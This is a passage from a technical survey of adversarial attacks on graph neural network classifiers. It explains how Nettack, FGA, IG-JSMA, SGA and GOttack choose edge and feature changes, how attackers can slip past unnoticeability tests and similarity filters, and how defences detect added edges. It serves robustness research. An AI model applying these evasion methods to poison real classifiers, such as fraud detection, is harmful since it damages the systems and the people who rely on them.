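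where $E_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ have appeared together and 0 otherwise, and $d_j$ is the number of words with which $j$ has appeared. The attacker may add $i$ only if this probability is more than half of the maximum, which a word would reach if it had appeared with every word in $S_u$. Removing a word is always acceptable, since it creates no new combinations.

Suppose an abstract contains three words that have appeared with 50, 100 and 1,000 other words. Their contributions to the sum are 0.02, 0.01 and 0.001, so a new word needs a total above 0.0155. It passes if it has appeared with only the first of the three, but fails if it has appeared with only the other two. The test gives little weight to words that appear with almost everything, because appearing with them is weak evidence that a new word belongs in a particular abstract.

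The test changes which words the attack chooses. Without it, the ten most frequent changes to papers on neural networks included "david", which occurred in none of the original papers in that class. For papers on probabilistic models, they included "chemical", which had occurred once. With the test, the most frequent changes to neural network papers included "probability", "bayesian" and "inference", which had occurred 38, 28 and 27 times in the original papers. The improvement was less consistent for probabilistic models, where the words that passed included "reported", which had occurred once, and "difference", which had occurred twice.

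The test checks each new word only against the paper's original words, not against the other additions. An attacker can therefore add two words that have never appeared together, as long as each passes separately. The words that pass most easily may also make a different class more plausible. For example, an abstract on neural networks that gains the words "bayesian", "inference" and "probability" might really describe a paper on probabilistic methods, in which case the model's new answer might be correct.

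### Links between dissimilar nodes

Neither test measures whether the two nodes joined by a new edge are similar. In a homophilic graph, an attacker who wants to change the average over a target's neighbours gains most by adding neighbours that differ from the target. For the synthetic graphs in their study, Gosch and colleagues prove that the fastest way to change a node's most likely class is to delete edges to nodes in its own class and add edges to nodes in the other. These changes reduce homophily, which a defender can look for.

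*A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* predicts how much the best feature attack changes each node. In the paper's simplified model, the size of the change is proportional to the square root of one plus the node's degree, so a node with 99 neighbours receives a change five times as large as a node with three. A defender could use this to decide which nodes' features to check. The paper leaves edge changes for future work, so it does not show which edges to suspect.

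The simplest defence against links between dissimilar nodes is a similarity filter, such as the one in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (Wu et al., 2019), which compares the features at the two ends of each edge and deletes the edge if they are too different. For word features, a common measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of words two papers share divided by the number that appear in either. Two papers with 20 words each and two in common have a similarity of $2/38$, about 0.05. The threshold is difficult to choose. If the filter removes only edges between papers with no words in common, an attacker can avoid it by choosing a neighbour that shares one word, or by using one more change to add a shared word. A higher threshold makes evasion harder but also deletes more genuine citations.

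Xu and colleagues use the pattern of links as well. They consider only added edges, partly because adding is usually easier: an author can cite another paper, but cannot remove a citation that someone else has made. Their detector gives each edge a score for how suspicious it is, and combines three methods:

- **Link prediction.** A model learns from the changed graph which pairs of nodes tend to have links. If the attacker has added few edges, they should have little effect on what the model learns, and the model should give them low scores.
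- **Graph generation.** A second model learns to generate graphs like small samples of the changed graph. If each sample contains 5% of the edges, a single added edge is absent from 95% of samples. With ten added edges, at least half of the samples are still clean.
- **Outlier detection.** When the attacker adds many edges, most samples contain some of them and the first two methods become less reliable. But the added edges are then more likely to stand out from the others.

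The design exploits a trade-off for the attacker. A single edge is hard to spot as an outlier but leaves the training samples mostly clean, while a large group contaminates them but is easy to spot. Outlier detection achieved an AUC above 0.9 for targets with more than ten neighbours. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen added edge gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Across four types of attack, the full detector achieved an AUC above 0.8 without information about the attack type and about 0.85 with it.

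These figures show that added edges differ measurably from genuine ones even when the budget is small, but the added edges may still be hard to find. An AUC of 0.8 means that, on average, a fifth of genuine edges look more suspicious than an added one. If that held across Cora-ML, a defender looking for one added edge would first have to inspect about 1,600 genuine edges on average. The detector is therefore more useful for deciding which edges to check first than for deleting edges automatically. Xu and colleagues also report that an adaptive attack designed with full knowledge of their detector rarely succeeded, though, as with any defence, how much this proves depends on the strength of the attack.

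### Constraints beyond the degree distribution

One response to this criticism is to make attacks pass more tests. *Structack* (2021) describes an attack that links nodes with few connections and few neighbours in common. It adds a test on clustering coefficients, and counts an attack as unnoticeable only if the distributions of both degrees and clustering coefficients pass. A node's clustering coefficient is the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other. If a node has four neighbours and three of the six possible pairs are linked, its coefficient is 0.5. Adding a neighbour with no links to the others lowers it to 0.3.

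Such tests do not necessarily cover every attack. On the densely connected network of political blogs, *DeepInsight* found that Nettack tends to increase, rather than reduce, the number of neighbours that the target shares with other nodes. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* proposes another property, degree assortativity, which is the tendency of nodes to link to others of similar degree. But Gosch and colleagues point out that the paper only measures this property and does not restrict the attack.

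Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, address homophily directly. In an injection attack, the attacker creates new nodes and links them to the graph instead of changing edges between existing nodes. Gosch and colleagues credit Chen and colleagues with two measures of homophily, one centred on nodes and one on edges. Injection is well suited to preserving homophily because the attacker also chooses the new nodes' features and can make them resemble their neighbours. An attacker who only flips edges must choose among existing nodes with the features they already have. In both cases, resemblance limits the attack, because the more a new neighbour resembles the target, the less it changes an average of their features.

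An attacker can also rewire existing edges so that some property of the graph stays fixed. The simplest way is to move one end of an edge from one node to another, which preserves the number of edges but changes the degrees of both nodes. According to *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, *Attacking Graph Convolutional Networks via Rewiring* (Ma and colleagues, 2019) trains an attacker to rewire edges while preserving their number. An attacker can preserve every degree by replacing the edges $a$–$b$ and $c$–$d$ with $a$–$d$ and $c$–$b$. This takes four flips (two deletions and two additions), but Nettack's degree statistic stays at zero.

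Gosch and colleagues use these swaps to argue against the degree test. An attacker could repeat them on random pairs of edges and rewire the whole graph without changing its degree distribution. If $a$ and $b$ belong to one class and $c$ and $d$ to another, a single swap replaces two edges within classes with two edges between them. A graph can therefore pass the test after losing most of the information its edges carried about the classes.

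Spectral measures depend on how edges are arranged as well as how many each node has. They use the eigenvalues of a matrix such as the normalised Laplacian, which is the identity matrix minus a normalised adjacency matrix. Lin, Blaser and Wang (2022), in *Graph Structural Attack by Perturbing Spectral Distance*, measure how far an attack moves these eigenvalues. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* explains that their attack maximises this distance to do more harm. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden could use the same measure as a constraint by keeping the distance small. Evidence that such a constraint may matter comes from a 2020 defence by Entezari and colleagues, which *A Separation Principle* also cites. The defence reconstructs the adjacency matrix from its ten largest singular values and removes most of the damage from Nettack-style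 changes. Those changes had largely affected the parts of the matrix that the defence discarded, and the degree test does not check those parts.

### When a few edges change the correct answer

A change that passed every test above could still make a different class correct. To measure how often this happens, Gosch and colleagues generated graphs for which they could calculate the correct class. Each graph has 1,000 nodes in two classes of roughly equal size. Two nodes are linked with probability 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they don't. This gives the average node about three neighbours from its own class and 0.75 from the other, to match Cora. Each node also has 21 numerical features, drawn from a normal distribution around its class mean. The distance between the class means, $K$, controls how well the features distinguish the classes.

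Because the researchers know how they generated the graph, they can calculate which class is more likely for any node, given its features, its links and the classes of the other nodes. They call this method the Bayes classifier, and no other classifier makes fewer errors on average. They treat its answer as correct both before and after an attack. At $K=1$, it was right for 68.4% of nodes using features alone and 91.7% using links as well.

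A short calculation shows why a few edges can change its answer. A neighbour from a given class multiplies the odds in favour of that class by $0.63/0.15=4.2$. On a logarithmic scale, that is $\ln 4.2\approx1.44$. At $K=1$, a node's own features contribute only 0.5 on average in favour of its class. Suppose a node has three neighbours from its own class and one from the other. Ignoring the tiny effect of absent links, the total in favour of its class is

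$$0.5+(3-1)\times1.44\approx3.4,$$

which corresponds to a probability of about 97%. Three more neighbours from the other class reduce the total to about −0.9, and the probability to 28%. The other class is now the better answer, so a model that keeps its original prediction has the wrong one.

Gosch and colleagues generated ten training graphs for each value of $K$ and added 1,000 test nodes to each, one at a time. For each budget, they added as many links as it allowed from the test node to nodes of the other class, and counted how often the Bayes classifier's answer changed. The table gives the percentage of test nodes for which the correct answer changed.

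| Flips at the node | $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 31.2 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 28.8 | 5.1 |
| 4 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 9.8 |
| Degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 9.0 |
| Degree plus two | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 24.8 |

The last row shows the budget that Zügner and colleagues used for Nettack. At $K=1$, it was enough to change the correct class of almost every node. The percentages are lower bounds, because other changes within the same budget might also succeed. The percentages fall as $K$ grows because the features alone are then nearly enough to identify the class, with 97.5% accuracy at $K=4$.

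Many successful attacks still cause the model to make a genuine mistake. This happens, for example, when one new edge changes the model's prediction but it would take three to change the correct class. Gosch and colleagues count a changed graph as adversarial only if the model was right originally, the correct class stays the same, and the prediction changes. They found many such graphs within the same budgets. They also define the reverse case, over-robustness, in which the correct class changes but the model keeps its old prediction.

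The measure of over-robustness compares how many changes a model resisted in total with how many it resisted before the correct class changed. With a budget equal to the target's degree and $K=0.5$, 30.3% of a GCN's apparent robustness was over-robustness. This figure comes from an attack designed to expose the problem, which links the target to nodes of the other class whose features are as close as possible to the target's. The GCN relies on features and hardly reacts, while the Bayes classifier also uses the neighbours' classes. Against Nettack, which searches for the most damaging changes, the share fell to 11.4%. Adding label propagation, a method that spreads the known classes along the edges, reduced the 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy on unchanged graphs.

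A similarity filter, which compares features, would miss links to these deceptively similar neighbours, even though those links can change which class is correct.

Over-robustness is harder to establish on real graphs because nobody knows the exact probabilities. Gosch and colleagues ran a variant of the same attack on Cora-ML and found that a GCN's predictions for nodes with one neighbour typically stayed the same after more than ten changes. They suspect that the most resistant predictions are over-robust, but the experiment cannot confirm this, because ten links to similar papers in another field might show that a paper belongs to that field, or might be irrelevant citations that a good classifier should ignore.

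This argument assumes that a node's correct class is the one the graph makes most likely. In the synthetic graphs, however, the researchers choose a node's class first and then generate its links, so adding false links later changes which class the graph makes more likely but not the class they originally chose. A fraudster who adds links to honest customers is still a fraudster, and a model that continues to classify him as one is right. But if someone takes over an honest user's account and starts making new connections, the account's correct class has changed, and a model that ignores the new links is wrong. Gosch and colleagues have this second case in mind when they suggest label propagation as a defence. The two cases could produce the same changes to the graph, so a definition of robustness has to specify which one it covers.

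Ignoring changes in the correct class may have only a limited effect on comparisons between models. In the synthetic experiments, the models ranked in the same order under strong attacks whether or not the researchers accounted for these changes. Under weak attacks, the order could change significantly.

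## Greedy search, one change at a time

Once an attacker has a budget and a list of allowed changes, he still has to choose among them. Greedy search chooses one change at a time:

1. Score every allowed single change by how much it would help the attack.
2. Make the change with the best score.
3. Score the candidates again on the changed graph, and repeat until the budget runs out.

With $M$ candidate changes and a budget of $\Delta$ changes, greedy search computes about $\Delta M$ scores. A direct attack with five edge flips on Cora-ML needs about 14,000 scores, whereas an exhaustive search would check about $1.5\times10^{15}$ sets of flips.

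Greedy methods differ mainly in how they compute the score. Some calculate the true effect of each flip on a model, which requires a separate calculation for every candidate. Others use the gradient, which scores all candidates at once but can be wrong about the size or even the sign of an effect. Both usually compute the score on a surrogate model, so a flip that scores well may still fail against the victim model.

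### Nettack's simplified model

Nettack calculates true effects, and Zügner and colleagues made this affordable by simplifying the model. They remove the ReLU from a two-layer GCN, which leaves two weight matrices next to each other. Their product is just another matrix, $W$, so the model becomes

$$Z=\mathrm{softmax}(\hat{A}^2XW).$$

For a target $v$ with original class $y$, the attack maximises the surrogate loss

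$$\mathcal{L}_s=\max_{c\neq y}\,[\hat{A}^2XW]_{vc}-[\hat{A}^2XW]_{vy}.$$

This is the log-probability difference from the first section. Softmax computes both probabilities by dividing by the same number, which cancels in the difference, so Nettack can omit softmax.

When the attacker changes only edges, $XW$ is constant. Each of its rows holds the class scores that one node's own features would give, and the target's scores are a sum of those rows, weighted by the entries in the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$. To score an edge flip, Nettack therefore only has to compute how the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ changes.

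The full attack works as follows:

1. Train the surrogate on the original graph and keep $W$ fixed from then on.
2. List the edge flips that involve at least one node under the attacker's control and pass the degree test, and the feature changes that pass the word test.
3. Calculate the surrogate loss that would result from each edge flip.
4. Find the best feature change from the gradient, which is exact for features in this model.
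5. Compare the best edge flip with the best feature change, and make the one that gives the higher loss.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the budget runs out.
7. Train the victim on the changed graph.

To measure exactly how each candidate change affects a poisoning attack, the attacker would have to retrain the model every time, which would be far too slow. Nettack's search therefore never trains a model on the changed graph. It assumes that changes that fool a fixed linear model will also fool a nonlinear model trained on the changed graph.

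### Updating one row of the matrix

Recomputing the target's row of $\hat{A}^2$ from scratch for thousands of candidates would waste most of the work, because a single flip changes only a few of the terms in each entry. Write $\tilde{a}_{vk}$ for the entries of $A+I$. The entry of $\hat{A}^2$ for the target $v$ and another node $w$ is

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{vw}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v\tilde{d}_w}}\sum_k\frac{\tilde{a}_{vk}\,\tilde{a}_{kw}}{\tilde{d}_k}.$$

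The sum has one term for every node $k$ through which information can pass from $w$ to $v$ in two steps, where staying in place counts as a step. Flipping the edge between $m$ and $n$ changes that edge and the degrees of $m$ and $n$, so only the terms for $k=m$ and $k=n$ can change. With primes for values after the flip, the update that Zügner and colleagues derive is equivalent to

$$[\hat{A}'^2]_{vw}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}'_v\tilde{d}'_w}}\left(\sqrt{\tilde{d}_v\tilde{d}_w}\,[\hat{A}^2]_{vw}+\sum_{k\in\{m,n\}}\left[\frac{\tilde{a}'_{vk}\tilde{a}'_{kw}}{\tilde{d}'_k}-\frac{\tilde{a}_{vk}\tilde{a}_{kw}}{\tilde{d}_k}\right]\right).$$

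The update undoes the old normalisation, replaces the two terms that changed, and applies the new normalisation. This takes the same small number of operations whatever the size of the graph.

We can check this on the chain of three papers from the first section. Paper $a$ is linked to $b$, and $b$ to $c$, so $\tilde{d}_a=\tilde{d}_c=2$ and $\tilde{d}_b=3$. The weight of $c$'s words in the prediction for $a$ is $\frac16$. To find the weight after adding a link between $a$ and $c$, we first undo the normalisation, which gives $2\cdot\frac16=\frac13$. The terms for $k=a$ and $k=c$ rise from zero to $\frac13$ each, which brings the total to 1. Dividing by $\sqrt{3\cdot3}=3$ gives a new weight of $\frac13$, which matches the earlier result.

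The update has to be repeated for each node within two steps of the target, since the other entries of the row are zero. If $h$ is the number of those nodes, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of nodes under the attacker's control, $N$ the number of nodes in the graph and $D$ the number of features, the running time is

$$O\big(\Delta\cdot|\mathcal{A}|\cdot(N h+D)\big).$$

Each controlled node has up to $N$ possible partners for an edge and up to $D$ features to switch. The degree test does not increase this bound, because its statistic can also be updated in constant time. An influencer attack through five nodes takes about five times as long as a direct attack with the same budget.

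### What the 2018 experiments found

Zügner and colleagues ran the experiment described in the first section on five random splits of each graph and retrained the victim ten times after each attack. On Cora-ML, a GCN correctly classified 1% of targets after direct attacks and 67% after influencer attacks.

Being able to change the target's own edges mattered more than having a good search algorithm. Adding random edges at the target left 61% of classifications correct, slightly fewer than a careful search that could not touch the target. The gap was much larger on PolBlogs, where random edges left 36% correct and the search left 86%.

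They also tested whether changes computed on the linear surrogate would fool quite different models. Column Network is another neural network that combines information from neighbouring nodes. DeepWalk learns a representation of each node from random walks through the graph, without using features or class labels. A separate classifier then predicts the classes from these representations. The table gives the percentage of targets that each model classified correctly after training on the changed graph.

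| Attack | Column Network: Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs | DeepWalk: Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 71 | 63 | 84 | 76 | 92 |
| Nettack, direct | 17 | 20 | 47 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Nettack, influencer | 68 | 54 | 62 | 59 | 48 | 91 |
| Random | 52 | 52 | 56 | 46 | 38 | 30 |

The figures for unchanged graphs come from the poster that Zügner and colleagues presented with the paper. The paper swaps these figures between the two models, which must be a mistake, since the influencer attack would then have raised DeepWalk's accuracy on PolBlogs from 63% to 91%.

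Direct attacks transferred almost perfectly to DeepWalk, even though it has no graph convolutions. This suggests that the attack damages the information in the target's edges rather than exploiting a quirk of the surrogate. Column Network was more robust, especially on PolBlogs, where Nettack was only nine points more effective than random edges.

Another experiment gave Nettack only part of the graph, starting with the target's neighbours and moving outwards, and trained its surrogate on that part alone. The researchers then copied the changes into the full graph and trained a GCN on it. Direct attacks still did substantial damage when the attacker saw 10% of the graph, or about 280 papers, although they needed more changes than with full knowledge. Influencer attacks needed about 75% of the graph. Direct attacks probably need less of the graph because the attacker only has to know the target's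 surroundings and a few nodes of another class to link to.

In one example from *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019) used Nettack to attack a Cora-ML paper with three neighbours. Nettack removed the link to a paper whose Jaccard similarity to the target was 0.113, and added links to two papers that had no words in common with the target. It changed no words, although it was free to do so. In tests by Zügner and colleagues, structural changes also raised the surrogate loss faster than feature changes. Adding an edge brings in all of a neighbour's features at once, whereas switching a word changes only one entry.

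### Scoring flips by gradient

An attacker who scores flips by gradient can use the GCN itself, including its ReLU, as the surrogate, and can score every pair of nodes with one calculation. GradArgmax, an early version by Dai and colleagues, calculates the gradients only once and then makes the $\Delta$ changes with the largest gradients. Its memory-saving form has gradients only for existing edges, so it can only delete edges. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* points out that a direct attack with a budget equal to the target's degree would then delete all of the target's edges.

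Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Gradient Attack on Network Embedding*, removed both restrictions. Their method, FGA, trains a GCN and calculates the derivative of the target's cross-entropy with respect to every entry of the adjacency matrix. Since an undirected edge fills two entries, it averages the two derivatives. It then picks the pair of nodes with the largest absolute derivative, adding an edge if the derivative is positive and removing one if it is negative. It skips pairs where the edge to be added already exists or the edge to be removed doesn't. After each flip, it recalculates all the derivatives.

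Chen and colleagues chose 20 random targets per class and allowed up to 20 flips for each. The table shows how often the attacks on a GCN succeeded, with the average number of flips in brackets, counting each failure as 20 flips. DICE deletes some of the target's edges at random and links the target to random nodes of other classes.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA, any edge | 100% (2.5) | 100% (3.5) | 88% (8.4) |
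| FGA, only the target's edges | 100% (3.2) | 100% (3.9) | 86% (8.8) |
| FGA, only other edges | 88% (6.8) | 91% (7.7) | 26% (17.6) |
| Nettack | 93% (6.1) | 88% (6.9) | 83% (11.9) |
| DICE | 55% (9.1) | 70% (9.9) | 50% (11.9) |

These results seem to contradict those of Zügner and colleagues, who found a gradient baseline weaker than Nettack on all three networks. But in this comparison, Nettack could only make changes that passed its degree test, while FGA could flip any edge. FGA also took its gradients from a GCN, the same kind of model as the victim, while Nettack used the linear surrogate. Either difference could explain FGA's advantage, so the table doesn't show that gradients are better scores than exact effects.

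FGA's changes also transferred to other models, though it needed more of them. When it could flip only the target's edges on Cora, it needed an average of 3.2 flips against a GCN and between 5.6 and 6.4 against DeepWalk and four other methods of representing nodes. FGA ran considerably faster than Nettack, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the time Nettack spends checking degrees.

#### Averaging the gradient along a path

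Wu and colleagues tried to make the gradient itself more accurate. They illustrate the problem with ReLU, whose value rises by 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, although the gradient they compute at 0 is 0. Their remedy is integrated gradients, a technique that other researchers had developed to explain the predictions of image classifiers. It averages the gradient over many points between a baseline input $x'$ and the actual input $x$:

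$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In practice, a sum over a number of steps, such as 20, replaces the integral.

If only one edge's weight moved from 0 to 1 along this path, the result would be exactly the true effect of the flip, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. But the attacker would need a separate path for each candidate. Wu and colleagues instead move the whole matrix together. To score deletions, they start from a graph without edges and strengthen all the existing edges at the same rate. To score additions, they start from a graph in which every pair of nodes has an edge. The same few gradient calculations then score every candidate, but each score is a share of the total difference between two very different graphs, not the effect of one flip.

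In the earlier averaging example, deleting the neighbour that scores 4 lowers the margin by 1. The ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 0.67, while integrated gradients along the shared path predict 1.32, which is almost as far off in the other direction.

Real models may behave better than this example. For one target in a trained GCN, Wu and colleagues deleted each nearby edge in turn and recorded the true change in the prediction. Most deletions had almost no effect. Integrated gradients with 20 steps reproduced this pattern, while the ordinary gradient assigned some importance to nearly every edge.

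Their attack, IG-JSMA, uses these scores to lower the probability of the predicted class. On 100 random targets each from Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs, it left 0%, 1% and 1% classified correctly, compared with 4%, 6% and 4% for the same attack with ordinary gradients. It did only slightly better than Nettack. On 40 targets from Cora-ML, Nettack left one correct and IG-JSMA none, and on Citeseer each left one. IG-JSMA sorts its candidates once and works down the list, so it ignores any effect that one flip has on the value of the next. Its success suggests that these interactions matter little when a direct attacker has a large budget.

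The ranking changed when Wu and colleagues deleted all edges between papers with no words in common before training. The GCN then classified 75% of the Cora-ML targets correctly after IG-JSMA and 60% after Nettack. Neither attack took the filter into account, so the comparison is better evidence of which edges each attack tends to choose than of how well an attack could do against the filter.

### Searching fewer candidates

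Even with fast scoring, considering every node as a possible partner becomes expensive on large graphs. One response is to search only the part of the graph that can affect the target. SGA, the method in *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph*, uses the same linear model as Nettack but scores flips by gradient:

1. Extract the target and all nodes within two steps, with the edges among them. These are enough to compute the target's prediction exactly.
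2. Find the target's most probable wrong class, and consider the nodes in that class as new neighbours.
3. Keep only the $\Delta$ nodes for which a link to the target has the largest gradient, since the attacker cannot add more than $\Delta$ edges anyway.
4. Flip the edge with the best gradient in this small graph. If the flip adds an edge, bring in the new neighbour's own edges, which now lie within reach of the target.
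5. Calculate the gradients again and repeat.

If $d$ is the average degree, Nettack's time for a direct attack is proportional to $\Delta N d^2$ and SGA's to $\Delta(d^2+\Delta)d^2$, a ratio of $N/(d^2+\Delta)$. On PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 papers and an average degree of 4.5, the ratio is about 800 when the budget equals the average degree. The paper reports that SGA was up to 1,976 times as fast as Nettack in direct attacks on PubMed, and up to 5,753 times as fast in influencer attacks. The saving should shrink on dense graphs, where $d^2$ is larger. For example, on a network of Reddit posts with an average degree of about 100, two steps can reach about 10,000 nodes.

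The paper also divides the model's class scores by a constant greater than 1 before applying softmax. It argues that an overconfident model otherwise gives the correct class a probability so close to 1 that the gradient vanishes. This happens because of rounding. The loss, as in Nettack, is a difference between two log-probabilities, so the softmax normalising term cancels. With exact arithmetic, dividing the scores by a constant would shrink every gradient by the same factor and leave their order unchanged.

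SGA's shortcuts can exclude good attacks. SGA fixes one wrong class as its target at the start, even if another would become easier to reach after a few flips. It also chooses candidate neighbours by their initial gradients, so it leaves out any node that becomes useful only after another change.

*GOttack* (Alom, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) instead selects candidate nodes by their structural role. It counts how often each node occupies each position in connected patterns of up to five nodes. There are 30 such patterns, with 73 positions in total, known as orbits. Orbit 15 is the end of a chain of five nodes, four edges from the other end. Orbit 18 is an endpoint in a pattern with a branch, three edges from another endpoint. GOttack considers only nodes whose two most frequent orbits are 15 and 18. These nodes tend to lie on the outskirts of the graph. It then scores a link between the target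 and each of these nodes using Nettack's surrogate loss and fast update. The counts don't depend on the target, so the attacker computes them once per graph.

Alom and colleagues arrived at this rule by noticing that several existing attacks often chose nodes of this kind. Their explanation is that a random walk takes longer to reach such nodes, and that distant nodes are more likely to belong to another class. Degree may be at least as important. Nodes on the outskirts usually have few neighbours, and a GCN gives such nodes more weight. Suppose the target has three neighbours and the attacker adds a fourth, with no neighbours in common. If the new neighbour had one link before, its own words get a weight of

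$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{5\cdot3}}\left(\frac15+\frac13\right)\approx0.14$$

in the target's prediction. If it had nine links before, the weight is only about 0.04.

The paper reports that GOttack had the highest average misclassification rate across 155 tasks and took about 55% of the time that the fastest competing attack needed. The higher success rate is more surprising than the speed, because for the first flip GOttack chooses from a subset of the edges that Nettack would consider, using the same score. With the same surrogate and without the degree test, its first choice can match Nettack's surrogate loss but never exceed it. Any advantage must come from later flips, from Nettack's extra constraints, or from changes that happen to transfer better. In the later benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, which all four GOttack authors co-wrote, a single flip made after training caused a GCN to misclassify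 28.5% of Cora targets with GOttack and 29.6% with Nettack.

### When greedy search fails

Greedy search failed on the earlier example with nodes $u$ and $x$ because no single flip had any effect. It can also fail when every flip has a clear effect and the scores are exact. One example uses the model that averages once over a target and its neighbours. The target scores −1 and has two neighbours that score 14 each, so its margin is 9. The attacker has two flips, each of which can either delete one of the target's edges or link the target to a new node that scores −11.

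| Flips | Margin |
|---|---|
| Delete one neighbour | 6.5 |
| Insert one node | 4 |
| Insert one node, delete one neighbour | 0.67 |
| Insert two nodes | 1 |
| Delete both neighbours | −1 |

Greedy search begins with an insertion because that gives 4, which is lower than the 6.5 from a deletion. The lowest value it can then reach is 0.67, so the attack fails. Deleting both neighbours would have succeeded, because the target's own features already favour the wrong class and only its neighbours keep the prediction correct. Greedy search misses this option because after one deletion the remaining neighbour still dominates the average.

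For a budget of one, a greedy search with exact scores does find the best change to the model it scores, simply because it tries them all. For larger budgets, a classical result in combinatorial optimisation gives a guarantee under two conditions. Let $f(S)$ be the damage done by a set of changes $S$, with $f(\emptyset)=0$. An extra change must never reduce the damage, and its contribution must never grow as the set gets larger:

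$$f(S\cup\{e\})-f(S)\;\ge\;f(T\cup\{e\})-f(T)\qquad\text{whenever } S\subseteq T \text{ and } e\notin T.$$

This property of diminishing returns is called submodularity. Suppose the budget is $k$ changes and the attacker has not yet matched the damage of the best possible set. Adding all $k$ changes in that set would close the gap. By diminishing returns, their separate contributions add up to at least the whole gap, so at least one of them closes at least $1/k$ of it. Greedy search closes at least that fraction at each step, so after $k$ steps the gap is at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the best possible damage. This is less than 37% for any budget, so greedy search achieves at least 63% of the optimum. With five changes, it achieves at least 67%.

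Edge flips violate both conditions. In the table above, the first deletion lowers the margin by 2.5 and the second by 7.5, so returns increase. In the example with $u$ and $x$, adding a third edge made the prediction correct again, so an extra change can reduce the damage. So the 63% guarantee does not apply to any of the greedy edge attacks described here.

Attacks on features are more likely to meet the conditions. In *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem*, Ma and colleagues connect changing the features of a few chosen nodes to influence maximisation, the problem of choosing a few people in a network so that a message spreads as widely as possible. In standard models of spreading, the expected reach has diminishing returns. For the guarantee to carry over, the number of misclassified nodes must behave like that reach. Changing one more node's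 features must never repair a prediction, and changing two nodes must never do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. A real network can break the second requirement whenever a prediction survives either change but not both. *GAIM* (2024) also treats the attack as influence maximisation, and criticises earlier feature attacks for choosing the nodes and their feature changes in separate steps.

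The linear surrogate gives a stronger guarantee for features. For a given set of edges and a given wrong class, the effects of feature changes are additive, so taking the largest contributions first is optimal. Repeating this for each wrong class finds the best feature attack. Nettack's word test does not affect this, because it checks each word separately. But the guarantee covers only the surrogate's margin, and it no longer holds once the attacker mixes feature changes with edge flips.

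## Searching over node features

When an attacker changes only features, the normalised adjacency matrix $\hat{A}$ stays fixed throughout the search. With Nettack's linear surrogate, the attacker can therefore sort the possible changes instead of searching trillions of combinations. Much of that advantage is lost when the model has nonlinear layers, and features that come from a text someone has to write add another difficulty.

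### Binary, continuous and text features

A binary feature records whether something is present, such as a word in a Cora abstract, and the budget limits how many features the attacker can flip. Cora uses 1,433 words, so there are about $5\times10^{13}$ ways to choose five features to flip at a single node.

A continuous feature, such as an account holder's age or the frequency of a word, can change by a small amount, so gradient steps work much as they do on images. The attacker's budget needs to limit the size of the change rather than the number of changed entries, because a single entry could change enormously. *The Confidence Trap* suggests bounding the distance between the target's old and new features and using projected gradient descent, which follows the gradient and moves the result back within the bound whenever it falls outside. The paper attacks only edges, on the grounds that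 a bank fraudster can fake transactions more easily than he can change his age.

For continuous features, *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* limits the Frobenius norm of the changes, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. It also uses this norm in place of the number of switches on binary graphs, because the resulting problem has a closed-form solution. Three switches have a norm of $\sqrt3$, but so do many fractional changes that are impossible in binary data. If all 1,433 words have the same effect $g$ in a linear model, three switches have an effect of $3g$, while changing every entry by about 0.05 has the same norm and an effect of $\sqrt{3\cdot1433}\,g\approx66g$. The gap is smaller when a few words matter much more than the rest, but the continuous solution can still greatly overstate the effect of a binary attack.

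Other features are computed from text. A program may check for words from a fixed list, or a language model may turn the text into a vector of continuous numbers, called an embedding. The attacker can usually edit the text but not the vector, and one new word may change every number in an embedding. The budget for such an attack therefore has to limit the number of words or texts changed.

### Exact scores in a linear model

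In Nettack's surrogate, the lead of a wrong class $c$ over the correct class $y$ at target $v$ is

$$[\hat{A}^2XW]_{vc}-[\hat{A}^2XW]_{vy}=\sum_u\sum_i[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}\,X_{ui}\,(W_{ic}-W_{iy}).$$

Each feature appears in exactly one term, and no two features multiply each other. The derivative with respect to feature $i$ of node $u$ is therefore a constant:

$$\Upsilon_{ui}=[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}\,(W_{ic}-W_{iy}).$$

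Switching the feature on adds exactly $\Upsilon_{ui}$ to the lead, and switching it off subtracts the same amount, whatever else the attacker has switched. Zügner and colleagues pick the switch with the largest $|\Upsilon_{ui}|$ among those that increase the lead, which are absent features with a positive derivative and present features with a negative one.

For example, suppose a node's words have a propagation weight $[\hat{A}^2]_{vu}$ of 0.2, and several absent words each have a weight difference $W_{ic}-W_{iy}$ of 0.5. Adding one of these words reduces the target's margin, measured as a difference between scores before softmax, by $0.2\times0.5=0.1$. If the margin is 0.25, adding two words leaves it at 0.05 and adding a third brings it to −0.05, so the attack needs to add three words, in any order.

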